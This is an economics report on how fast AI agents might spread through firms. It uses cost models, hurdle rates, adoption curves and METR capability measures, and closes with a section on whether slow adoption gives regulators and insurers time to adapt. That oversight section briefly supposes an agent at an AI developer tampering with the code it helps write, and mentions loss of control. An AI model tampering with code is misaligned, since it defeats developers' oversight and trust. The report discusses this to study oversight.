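A department manager can often approve a subscription too small for headquarters to examine, and most small firms' AI spending is on that scale. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 700 US financial executives in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly 60% of smaller firms planned to invest less than $20,000 in AI in 2026, while around 30% of large firms planned to invest more than $1 million. The invented invoice agent costs $60,000 to set up, more than three times what most of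 the smaller firms planned to spend on AI that year.

The best measurement of this route comes from *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District* (Ngo and Waddell, 2026), which covers the Richmond Fed's region. Of more than 250 firms surveyed in June, 83% used AI in their operations. Yet among firms whose capital investment had grown, 40% had put none of that investment into AI, and another 30% had put in less than 10% of it. Either AI costs these firms little or they pay for much of it another way. One computer services firm in South Carolina said that its licences cost little compared with its capital spending, and that its survey answer left out the time its staff spent building AI tools.

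Another survey's results seem to conflict with this. People Matters, a human resources news site, reports that nearly 80% of US chief executives were investing at least 5% of their capital budgets in AI. But the main areas of investment included staff training, which accountants don't count as capital spending, so the executives may have had a broader budget in mind.

An operating budget makes it easier to start using agents, but it too can run out, as Uber's did. McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence* reports that 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. The survey had only 75 respondents, according to MarketScale's *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement*, so that figure is imprecise. Still, a manager who needs more money has to go back to the finance department. Tucker (2026), in *The Agentic Leadership Playbook*, tells finance chiefs that boards are now asking what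 return AI can deliver.

Operating purchases still need other kinds of approval. Creative Strategies' *The E/AI Index* finds that AI projects at most large companies still go through procurement, legal review and security checks. Operating spending is also easy to stop. *CEOs stung by surprise costs begin scaling back AI initiatives* (2026) describes a survey in which half of corporate leaders had scaled back or paused AI roll-outs. A firm that had spent $300,000 on a robot cell would have much more reason to keep using it.

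### Agents that arrive with existing software

Some firms get agents without deciding to buy them. Atlassian, whose software helps teams track projects and share documents, expected to add its AI tools to all its standard and higher-priced cloud subscriptions by the end of 2025. Most paid plans now include a usage allowance, and Atlassian was due to start charging for use above it on 3 December 2026. TechRepublic's *Atlassian Will Meter Rovo and Automation Dec. 3* (2026) describes the result as a variable operating cost. Under Atlassian's terms, extra usage is on by default, so customers that don't want to pay for it have to set a limit.

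Microsoft adopted a similar default in the same week for its Copilot Business licence, for firms with up to 300 users. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports an adjustable monthly limit of 4,000 credits per user, which the customer's software reseller can set to zero. The number of Copilot customers paying by usage grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September, and automated tasks had nearly doubled since July. Microsoft didn't publish new user numbers, so this growth may have started from a small base. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, expects other customers to accept usage-based pricing more slowly than programmers have.

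These figures measure availability and billing, not how much work customers let the agents do unsupervised. Bundling also removes only part of the set-up cost. An agent built into the accounting software already has access to the invoices, which could save most of the $20,000 that the invented firm spends connecting systems. The firm would still have to spend $40,000 cleaning its supplier records, setting payment limits and testing the agent.

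### Suppliers that charge by result

A supplier can also pay for the set-up itself and recover the cost through its fees. Suppose the invoice agent's supplier does this and needs a 15% return over three years. It then has to charge $1.31 a query for the set-up, on top of the $1 usage fee. The table compares this offer with the original plan.

| Invoice agent | Firm pays for set-up | Supplier pays for set-up |
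|---|---|---|
| Due before the first query | $60,000 | Nothing |
| Saving per year | $40,000 | $14,000 |
| Net present value at 9% | $41,000 | $35,000 |
| Net present value at 15% | $31,000 | $31,000 |
| Net present value at 25% | $18,000 | $27,000 |
| Saving per year if review takes six minutes instead of four | $20,000 | −$6,000 |

A firm with a 9% hurdle rate should pay for the set-up itself, while a firm with a 25% hurdle rate should take the supplier's offer. If review takes six minutes, the second firm can cancel after a few months and lose little. The supplier would then lose most of the $60,000, so it would probably insist on a minimum contract or charge more. If ten customers used the same accounting software and could share the cost of connection and testing, the price would fall from $2.31 to about $1.62 a query.

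Suppliers can go further and charge only when the agent succeeds. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software*, notes that this moves the risk of failure to the supplier but requires the contract to define success precisely. For example, a customer service agent may close a request without solving the customer's problem. The buyer also still pays its own staff to check results, which is the largest cost in the invoice project.

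OpenAI has begun to let some large customers pay only for completed tasks, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, report that 23% of companies building AI products charged by result in a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, up from 18% six months earlier. The survey counts suppliers, and nobody seems to have published how many buyers would have refused an agent on ordinary terms.

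There is less evidence on suppliers that pay for integration. Microsoft has set up a division whose engineers work with customers on their AI systems, but suppliers are short of skilled engineers too. Millward quotes Wayne Roye, the head of a company that sells and installs Microsoft products, who sees more value in building repeatable systems than in customising agents for each organisation. If other suppliers agree, firms with unusual procedures will wait longest for this kind of help.

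### Staff who adopt tools themselves

Free and low-cost public tools make it easy for employees to start using an agent before their employer has a policy on it. AllMind's *Firms and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a Richmond Fed survey from December 2025, reports that employees had AI tools at 70% of firms. At 40% of firms, employees had only public tools, and at 13% they had only tools the company provided.

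The survey covers AI tools in general, so it can't show how many employees use agents. McKinsey reports that business units buy AI on their own and that employees build agents outside the central IT department, sometimes unintentionally. In its experience, companies often can't account for 20% to 30% of their AI spending. That figure includes approved projects with poor records, so it isn't an estimate of unauthorised use. McKinsey also sells advice on managing these costs.

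Employees can delegate to an agent only what they are allowed to do themselves. An invoice clerk could have an agent draft replies, but couldn't authorize it to make payments the clerk isn't allowed to make. When staff adopt agents on their own, use is therefore likely to spread faster in drafting and research than in work that changes company records. Programmers may be an exception, because their ordinary accounts often let them change important systems.

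### Agents that set up other agents

If agents could do most of their own integration, much of the comparison with robots would no longer apply. If agents did 80% of the work of connecting the invoice agent and cleaning its data, the set-up cost would fall from $60,000 to $32,000, and the payback period from 18 months to about ten.

That still wouldn't be enough for a small firm. With 5,000 queries a year instead of 20,000, the agent saves $10,000 a year, worth $23,000 over three years at a 15% discount rate. The set-up would have to cost less than that, so agents would also have to do some of the testing and security work, where a mistake does more harm.

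This route is mostly conjecture, because nobody seems to have published set-up costs from before and after firms used agents for the work. The SaaSBench results suggest that agents aren't ready for it, but one technology firm told the Richmond Fed that AI "makes the cost of developing software very low". Another firm, in Virginia, said that it could produce more code but needed more people to write instructions, check the code and deal with customers. The two firms, both quoted by Ngo and Waddell, may well be describing the same change, in which building gets cheaper and checking makes up a larger share of the cost.

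### New firms built around agents

An established firm has to fit an agent to old records and procedures, but a new firm can design its own for agents from the start. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI similarly raised output far more in new code than in old.

The cloud is a precedent here too. Destefano, Kneller and Timmis used differences in the speed of fibre broadband to estimate how the cloud affected firms. Younger firms gained revenue, employees and productivity. Established firms didn't grow, and their productivity rose less. They also closed some sites and opened fewer new ones.

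Even a successful entrant takes time to displace its rivals. A new firm that starts with 0.1% of a market and doubles its share every year has about a quarter of the market after eight years. Few firms grow that fast for that long, and Jin and McElheran note that roughly half of young businesses fail within five years. Displacement could happen sooner if many new firms entered at once, or if established firms adopted agents because they feared new competitors. No one has measured either well for agents, so this route is plausible but unproven.

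### Would renting robots work as well?

Renting might not be enough to make robots spread quickly too, because it can leave much of the up-front cost in place. In the invented robot cell, the arm accounts for $100,000 of the $300,000 cost. If the firm rents the arm for $20,000 a year, it still pays $200,000 at the start and saves $70,000 a year after rent. The payback period falls from three years and four months to two years and ten months, so the cell still fails a two-year rule. There seem to be no public figures on how many factories rent robots by the hour or month.

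A supplier could rent out the whole cell, including the engineering, but it couldn't resell the engineering if the customer left. To recover the $200,000 engineering cost over two years at 9%, it would have to charge about $114,000 a year for the engineering alone, more than the cell saves. Over eight years, $36,000 a year would be enough. The supplier therefore needs a long contract, which commits the customer almost as firmly as buying the cell would. A rented agent that needed a lot of custom work would have the same problem.

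Short rentals are easier to offer when robots need less custom work, as with security robots. But a series of customers cancelled their security robot contracts, so renting didn't help enough when the robots weren't worth the fee.

The nearest evidence comes from Hungary, where integrators' customers, mostly smaller firms, avoid some of the fixed cost of adopting robots. About a third of all Hungarian adopters are outside manufacturing, which fits the idea that a lower fixed cost brings in more firms. But Békés and colleagues couldn't observe how many of these firms would have bought robots without an integrator.

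### The suppliers' capital budgets

When a firm rents an agent, someone else has to buy the computers. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) describes Microsoft as one of the technology industry's largest spenders on cloud computing. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, was growing by 48% in results published in October. If Azure kept growing by 48% a year, it would double in about 21 months, and Microsoft would have to pay for most of the data centres before it could sell their capacity.

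Suppliers therefore have to decide whether these investments will pay, much as a factory does with a robot. To earn 9% on $1 million of servers that last four years, a supplier has to collect about $309,000 a year after running costs, or about $350,000 to earn 15%. If half of the invoice agent's $1 fee pays for hardware, the higher return adds only about seven cents to the fee. For most customers, a moderate rise in suppliers' cost of capital would matter less than a slight increase in review time.

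A shortage of computing power could matter much more. If it doubled the fee to $2 a query, the invoice project's net present value at 15% would fall from $31,000 to about −$14,000. Suppliers could also keep the price the same but limit each customer's use. If the agent could handle only half of the queries, the clerks would need to work about 1,000 more hours a year. A firm that had already let those clerks go would be worse off than one that had never bought the agent.

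Some companies have started to ration AI, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by SmarterX. SmarterX also reports that model providers are trying to balance supply and demand. Firms set most of the documented limits for their own staff to control costs, so these limits are weak evidence of a physical shortage. Suppliers also choose whom to serve. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October that he would rather have many business customers than a few that "buy a lot of capacity", and that bringing in ordinary businesses would take a decade.

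The effect of a fall in data-centre investment on users would depend on its cause. If suppliers cut back because demand was weak, they would have spare capacity and a reason to keep selling it as long as fees covered electricity and other running costs, so prices might fall. If lenders withdrew while demand was still growing, capacity would fall behind demand and users would face higher prices or tighter limits. These predictions come from the economics of sunk costs. Cloud computing is a poor test of them because its costs were falling as it spread.

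Customers whose suppliers sell at a loss would probably notice first. Intercom, which makes customer service software, initially charged $0.99 for each request its agent resolved, although it expected each to cost $1.21. Rike and Buchanan report that the agent later became profitable. If a supplier in the same position ran out of funding before its costs fell, it would have to raise its price by 22% to break even.

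## How many years could firm economics add to deployment timelines?

An agent usually costs something to set up, even if a firm rents it by the month, and a firm with little work for it can't recover that cost. A model based on this obstacle alone gives a rough idea of how long agents might take to spread.

### A model with one fixed cost

Suppose every firm that could use an invoice agent has to pay the same fixed cost, F, to set one up. What the firm saves after usage fees and review grows in proportion to its size. The firm adopts as soon as the saving, valued in today's money, exceeds F. Suppose also that firm sizes are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with many small firms and a few enormous ones. The share of firms that adopt is then

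share = Φ(ln(M/F) / σ)

Here M is the saving at the median firm, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms (the spread of firm sizes), and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x.

Take a spread of 1.5 and a median saving of $20,000, a little less than the invoice agent would save over three years at a firm with 5,000 queries a year. One firm in 20 is at least 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Such a firm saves at least e^(1.5 × 1.645), or 11.8, times as much as the median firm, which is $236,000. So 5% of firms adopt when set-up costs $236,000, and half adopt when it costs $20,000. If the cost falls by a fraction d each year, getting from 5% to 50% takes this many years:

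T = 1.645σ / −ln(1 − d)

That is about 23 years if the cost falls by 10% a year, but only 3.6 years if it halves every year.

| Firms that have adopted | Fixed cost | Share of all the work at those firms | Years if cost falls 10% a year | If it falls 35% | If it halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $236,000 | 44% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | $137,000 | 59% | 5.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 25% | $55,000 | 80% | 13.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
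| 50% | $20,000 | 93% | 23.4 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 90% | $2,900 | over 99% | 41.7 | 10.2 | 6.3 |

The spread of firm sizes matters less than the rate of decline. Raising the spread from 1.5 to 2 lengthens the 23 years to 31 and the 3.6 years to 4.7.

In the model, the biggest firms adopt first, so a forecast that counts work gives earlier dates than one that counts firms. The first 5% of firms to adopt have 44% of the work. The share of work follows the same curve as the share of firms, but σ²/−ln(1 − d) years earlier, which is 21 years if the cost falls by 10% a year and about three years if it halves every year. Real adoption is less concentrated in large plants. The model implies that the 6.4% of US manufacturing plants that had robots in 2022 would employ about half of all manufacturing workers, but they actually employed about a quarter, because many large plants have no robots.

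### How much of the delay comes from required returns?

A firm with a higher hurdle rate waits for the fixed cost to fall further before it adopts, and the model converts that further fall into years of delay. The table compares the invented eight-year robot cell, whose costs fall by 10% a year, with a three-year agent project, whose costs fall by 35% a year.

| The firm's rule, compared with a 9% hurdle rate | Extra delay for the robot | Extra delay for the agent |
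|---|---|---|
| 15% hurdle rate | 2 years | 3 months |
| Two-year payback | almost 10 years | 7 months |

The agent's delay is shorter partly because its savings arrive sooner and partly because its costs fall fast enough to make up the difference quickly. If its costs fell by only 10% a year, the delays would be about one year and just over two years. High required returns could therefore explain a good part of the slow spread of robots, but they would add little to the timeline for agents unless set-up costs fell slowly.

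### Which rate of decline is realistic?

Set-up costs are hard to observe, but we can use the model to infer how fast they fell from how fast adoption rose. In Germany, the share of manufacturing plants with robots rose from 5.2% to 8.2% in four years. In the model, set-up costs must fall by about 8% a year relative to the savings to produce that rise.

| Adoption record | Implied fall in fixed cost per year | Years from 5% to 50% at that pace |
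|---|---|---|
| Robots at German manufacturing plants, 2014 to 2018 | 8% | 28 |
| Robots at Danish manufacturers, 1990 to 2018 | 9% | 25 |
| Any AI at UK firms with ten or more employees, 2023 to 2026 | 35% | 6 |
| Any AI at US businesses, 2025 to 2026 | 35% | 6 |
| Agents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 2025 to 2026 | 42% | 5 |
| Agents at smaller organisations, 2025 to 2026 | none | never |

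The Danish row assumes that 1% of manufacturers had robots in 1990. The last two rows use McKinsey's survey, in which the share of larger organisations scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points in a year and the share of smaller ones didn't change. The assumed spread of firm sizes doesn't affect the right-hand column, because a wider spread means both that costs have further to fall and that they must have been falling faster to produce the observed rise.

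For robots, 8% to 10% a year is a reasonable estimate, since both records support it. It includes everything that made robots more worthwhile, including rising wages and better machines. The price of a complete welding system fell by only about 3% a year. If that had been the only change, the 23 years would have been more than 70.

The estimate for agents is much less certain. A chatbot subscription needs almost no set-up, so data on general AI use may be a poor guide to agents that change company records. McKinsey's figures do cover agents, but they come from only two rounds of one survey, and the results for the two groups of organisations suggest opposite trends. A cost decline of 20% to 50% a year seems plausible for routine office agents, which gives between 3.6 and 11 years. Even that range is partly a guess, because nobody has tracked the cost of setting up the same agent over several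 years.

### Published curves for agents

Most researchers who forecast adoption skip the firm's decision and fit an S-curve directly. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, use the standard logistic formula for five US metropolitan areas:

share = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of it, and k is the steepness. Going from 5% to 50% of the ceiling takes 2.94/k years, so the forecast depends largely on k.

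| Where k comes from | k | Years from 5% to 50% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the San Francisco Bay Area | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| Chosen for Seattle, Austin and Boston | 0.62 | 4.7 |
| Chosen for New York | 0.48 | 6.1 |
| Fitted to McKinsey's surveys of general AI use, 2017 to 2025 | 0.25 | 12 |
| Fitted to the share of job adverts on Indeed that relate to AI | 0.13 | 23 |
| Implied by a forecast from the research firm Gartner | 2.1 | 1.4 |

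The values Gupta and Kumar chose for the cities lie between the McKinsey fit and the Gartner forecast, neither of which is a good guide to agents. The McKinsey fit is based on nine annual figures for all kinds of AI. Gartner predicted that the share of business applications containing an agent would rise from under 5% in 2025 to 40% by the end of 2026, but a software company can add an agent to its product without any customer using it.

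The resulting curves are also well ahead of the adoption surveys. The San Francisco curve reaches half of its ceiling in spring 2024, before most agents were on sale, and about 62% in early 2025, when 11% of the large US companies in KPMG's poll said they were deploying agents. For October 2026, the curves give about 82% in San Francisco and 48% in New York, while only a quarter of US businesses were using any AI.

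Gupta and Kumar tested how k affects the share of 236 occupations that pass a threshold for moderate risk of displacement in San Francisco by 2027. The share is 2.5% with a k of 0.40, 71% with 0.85 and 87% with 1.20. Even 0.40 is well above the two values of k they fitted to data, so the test leaves out the slow case. They call a lag of two to three years between San Francisco and the other technology hubs their central finding, but the lag follows from the values they chose for each city.

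Their check against employment is also weak, so the curves are best read as scenarios. Between 2023 and 2024, jobs in the more exposed occupations did not shrink measurably faster than other jobs. They put more weight on 2025, when administrative and business support employment in the Bay Area fell by 9.3% in a year, but a weak local economy could have caused that as easily as agents.

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, add a group of users who try an agent because it is new and then lose interest:

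A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

N₀ is the share who start using the agent out of curiosity, and they leave at rate α. U is the share who will eventually find it useful, and they arrive at rate β. If the curious users leave quickly enough, total use dips before it recovers. This could produce a fall like the one in KPMG's poll at the end of 2025, although a change in respondents or definitions more likely caused that one.

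The main series in their analysis is synthetic, so it provides no evidence of how long adoption takes. They also describe a 12-week trial that randomly assigned 850 users to versions of a tool that were more or less closely integrated with their existing software. β was 0.24 a week for the closest integration and 0.12 for the loosest, so users would get halfway to the ceiling in about three weeks rather than six. If that is typical, staff take up an agent within weeks once it is in their software, and most of the years in a deployment timeline pass before then.

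### What the threshold model leaves out

The model treats a firm's saving as certain and positive. Alpay and Alpay value a task more carefully. They multiply the benefit of success by its probability, then subtract the expected cost of failure, the time people spend on the task and the nuisance of switching between programs. Suppose a finished task is worth $5 and a failure costs $100. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time loses 25 cents a task before the firm pays any fees or reviewers, and a large firm loses more than a small one because it runs more tasks. At 99%, the agent gains $3.95 a task. Better reliability can therefore lead many firms to adopt at once, even if a lower set-up cost would have persuaded none of them.

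Some firms discover reliability problems only after they deploy agents. Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, describes how Australia's Commonwealth Bank reversed a plan to cut 45 customer service jobs after its agents led to a surge in calls. She also cites a Gartner review in which fewer than 10% of companies' agent deployments were producing robust returns.

Regulation can add costs that better software doesn't reduce, for example by requiring a qualified person to approve every loan. It can also speed adoption by settling who is liable for an agent's mistakes.

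In the model, a firm adopts as soon as the project becomes profitable, but in practice a shortage of managers and engineers can delay it. Competition from rivals and new firms can bring adoption forward, but not at the many small firms that have too little work for an agent.

### Task length grows much faster than firms change

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If that doubling rate continues, they would reach a working month, about 167 hours,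 in nine or ten months. Over the same period, a set-up cost that falls by 35% a year would drop by less than a third.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% when *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons themselves are less certain, and one plausible error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of two minutes and of 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

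The bigger problem for a firm is that much of its work can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Epoch AI, a research group, found the recent acceleration in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may be weaker in work that is harder to verify.

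*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimates for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while the company figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The 26.7 hours was converted from a different capability index, not measured by METR. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

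A gap of 33 times is only about five doublings. If the horizon for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach today's extrapolated level in 18 months. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that rate between June and October. If that continues, the gap will widen, and unreliability could hold agents back for years.

OpenAI's research staff are close to a best case for adoption, since they build the agents and need little persuading to use them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, cites OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected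 other bottlenecks to make overall progress slower than those measures suggest. An insurance company with older systems has more of these bottlenecks.

### Will organisations or agents set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to set the pace of deployment, and their argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak. A firm has to find out where an agent fails, rearrange jobs around it and decide who answers for its mistakes, and people do these things at roughly the speed they always have. Electricity is the classic precedent. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one electric motor. The larger gains came after they rebuilt their floors around many small motors, which took decades.

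In July 2026, after a year of rapid progress, Narayanan restated the case in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine learning conference. He argued that the framework still holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. His most recent essay, Unger and Narayanan's *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), is more about AI's direction than its pace, and argues that researchers put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into helping them.

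Recent deployments give the slow view some support. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, looked at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers, and found that agents often depend on earlier work to clean up data and document procedures. That work is slow, but a firm that finished it years ago can now deploy agents quickly. Lorica notes that most of the published results come from suppliers or the firms themselves.

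Gupta and Kumar give a reason to expect faster deployment. They argue that earlier automation took over single tasks and left people to coordinate the rest, whereas an agent can also coordinate. If one person can catch the errors of fifty bookkeeping agents, a firm has a strong incentive to replace the whole role. But their example assumes that review is cheap, and review is the largest cost in the invoice project.

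Another argument for fast deployment is that agents could soon become good enough to install themselves. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that, if nobody deliberately slows down, an AI company will probably have a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, meaning a system the company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They base this on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. These dates are for research at AI companies, but a system that could replace their best researchers could presumably also handle installation tasks at other firms, such as connecting an accounting program to a mailbox.

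In the threshold model, 23% of firms adopt the invoice agent at the invented set-up cost of $60,000. If agents do enough of the set-up to cut that cost to $32,000, the share rises to 38%. Without their help, a set-up cost falling 10% a year would take six years to drop that far. But the cut happens only once, and the testing and security work would remain.

Cutting review time from four minutes to two would also raise the invoice agent's yearly saving from $40,000 to $60,000, which would lead as many firms to adopt it as cutting the set-up cost by a third. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether checking and permission will cost less as agents improve. The evidence favors the fast view in software, where tests can do some of the checking, and the slow view for established firms in most other industries. Still, a forecast of several decades looks too cautious for work done entirely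 on computers.

### Ranges by type of work

For each type of work, the table estimates how many years it might take for regular use of agents or robots to spread from 5% to 50% of the firms that have that work. The ranges are judgements informed by the model and the adoption records. They assume no ban and no leap in capability of the kind Lifland and colleagues expect.

| Type of work | Years from 5% to 50% of firms | Fall in fixed cost per year that this requires |
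|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 to 4 | 45% to 70% |
| Routine office work | 4 to 11 | 20% to 45% |
| Regulated work | 7 to 20 | 12% to 30% |
| Physical work | 12 to 30 | 8% to 19% |

In software, part of this period has already passed. In McKinsey's survey, 31% of larger organisations were scaling coding agents, and at a decline of 35% to 50% a year that share would reach half in one to two years. Firms with old code will benefit less from agents, so the share of programming that agents do could lag well behind the share of firms that use them.

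Using agents for invoices, customer queries and similar office work takes more integration, and mistakes are harder to catch automatically. If 5% of all firms with such work use agents for it by the end of 2026, the share would reach half sometime between 2030 and 2037. Big firms would probably adopt agents sooner, so agents could be handling half of the work some years before half of the firms use them.

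Regulated firms may use agents to prepare work long before they let them make decisions. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for grid planning, and engineers review the results and decide. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but people remain responsible for the final analysis, according to Lorica. The range in the table is for agents that complete the work without human approval. It is the least certain of the four because there is no adoption record to calibrate it against, and a single rule change could shift it by years.

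For physical work, the upper end matches the record of robot adoption in Denmark and Germany. The lower end would require the fixed cost to fall by nearly a fifth every year relative to the savings. The cost of engineering and project management for welding robots, the part of the fixed cost that better software could most easily reduce, fell only about 6% a year between 2005 and 2014.

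## Does slower deployment give overseers more time?

If agents for routine office work take four to 11 years to spread from 5% to half of firms, regulators, insurers and auditors should have some time to prepare. How much that time helps depends on what they can learn while few firms use agents, and on whether the most harmful uses come from ordinary firms.

### The case for an oversight window

Suppose an agent at one company starts paying invoices twice. If most other companies are still deciding whether to buy the agent, an insurer can study the claim, auditors can add a check for duplicate payments, and a regulator can require that check before the agent becomes common. If those companies had all installed the agent in the same month, the fault could have affected thousands of them before anyone understood the first case.

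In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what overseers could do with more time. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given how capable the AI is and how widely it has spread. Society assesses the risks, chooses responses, carries them out, measures how well they work and repeats the process. A response can prevent a harmful use, stop that use from doing harm, or limit the damage afterwards. If an agent might pay invoices twice, for example, a firm could bar it from paying large invoices, run a second program that looks for duplicates, or agree with suppliers on how they return overpayments.

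They also recommend that AI companies release their most advanced systems in stages, to give society longer to adapt. Firms that are slow to buy these systems have a similar effect, though no one plans it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes a related argument about terrorists and other bad actors. She calls the gap between the most advanced models and those anyone can get an "adaptation buffer". During that gap, overseers know what bad actors will soon be able to do and have a limited time to build defences. Unlike the oversight window that slow corporate buyers create, this buffer ends when a dangerous capability becomes easy to get, even if no firm has budgeted for it.

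Both arguments assume that overseers learn while they wait, but slow adoption gives them fewer cases to learn from. If a serious fault hits one adopting firm in 1,000 each year, 500 adopters will produce one case every two years, while 5,000 will produce five a year. Somebody also has to report the cases and act on them. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

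### AI developers don't wait for customers

The companies that build AI models can use them before selling them, so customers' hurdle rates don't delay this internal use. OpenAI's researchers, for example, already give agents research tasks that take a person two to four hours. If an agent tampered with the code it was helping to write, the harm could come before any customer had bought the model.

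One reply is that overseers can watch such developers closely because there are few of them. Training the most advanced models takes enormous computing clusters, which Toner considers a realistic target for policy. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that developers report how much computing power they use, register large training runs and test models for dangerous capabilities before release.

These measures are useful, but they would work equally well if customers adopted quickly, so even if the reply is right, slow adoption by customers gives overseers no extra time to address this risk. Toner also excludes loss of control over AI from her argument, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. If Lifland and his fellow forecasters are right that an AI company will probably have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, internal use could become much riskier while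 most offices still have no invoice agent.

### What if firms adopt all at once?

Most Danish manufacturers that bought robots did so in a single year, and firms could adopt agents just as abruptly. If they did so at different times, total adoption would still rise smoothly and wouldn't surprise a regulator. But many firms could adopt agents at once if a more reliable model made them profitable at thousands of firms in the same month, or if a software supplier switched an agent on for all its customers. A regulator who had seen the share of firms using agents stay at 5% for three years would then have little warning.

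When the same event prompts many firms to deploy agents, they often share a supplier, and testing that supplier's agent is easier than inspecting thousands of customers. Large firms also tend to adopt first, so overseers have fewer firms to supervise early on. If the first 5% of firms to adopt do about a quarter of the work, as the record of robot adoption suggests, an overseer of 100,000 firms could cover that quarter by watching 5,000 of them.

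Lessons from large firms may not apply well to small ones. A bank can assign a team to check its agents, while a ten-person shop may have only the owner to do it. If an agent is safe at the bank because of that team, an insurer could rely on its good record there and charge the shop too little. A long period of slow deployment is most useful if overseers also study some small firms and get advance notice when a supplier plans to switch an agent on by default.

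### Criminals have no capital budget

A fraudster who wants an agent to write phishing emails doesn't need a finance department's approval. The price of a given capability also falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

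Corporate hurdle rates don't slow this, so the reply has to depend on Toner's buffer. She describes two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay open versions of a new model, and defenders can start preparing earlier if forecasts improve. If tests show that a dangerous capability is a year away, and open versions will follow 18 months after it first appears, defenders have 30 months to prepare. Getting the forecast six months earlier would help them as much as delaying the open release by another six months, without keeping the model from anyone.

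Slow corporate adoption can even weaken security. Toner wants developers to build new security capabilities into widely used defensive software before attackers get them. That works only if hospitals, utilities and other likely targets install the software promptly. A hospital that rejects a $60,000 security agent because it fails a two-year payback test slows deployment but also leaves itself easier to attack.

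Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil.

### Safeguards have to earn a return too

The budget for the hypothetical invoice project already includes $10,000 for security and access permissions, $15,000 for testing and $40,000 a year for review. Suppose an insurer also wants full logs of the agent's actions and an outside audit, which together cost $15,000 a year.

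| Discount rate | Net present value before logs and audit | Net present value after |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | $41,000 | $3,000 |
| 15% | $31,000 | −$3,000 |

A firm with a 9% hurdle rate would still go ahead, but one with a 15% rate would have to drop the project or cut costs. The manager can't cut the usage fee without using the agent less, but could cut the audit without reducing the number of queries the agent answers.

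Some safeguards pay for themselves by preventing losses, so a firm that wants a high return should keep them. But it may drop a safeguard if other people bear most of the losses. Suppose one query in 100 contains a serious error, a reviewer catches 80% of such errors, and each error costs the firm $50 and its suppliers $450. Reviewing a query prevents an expected 40 cents of loss to the firm and $4 of loss in total. If a review costs $2, a firm that counts only its own losses should skip it, even though society would be better off with the review.

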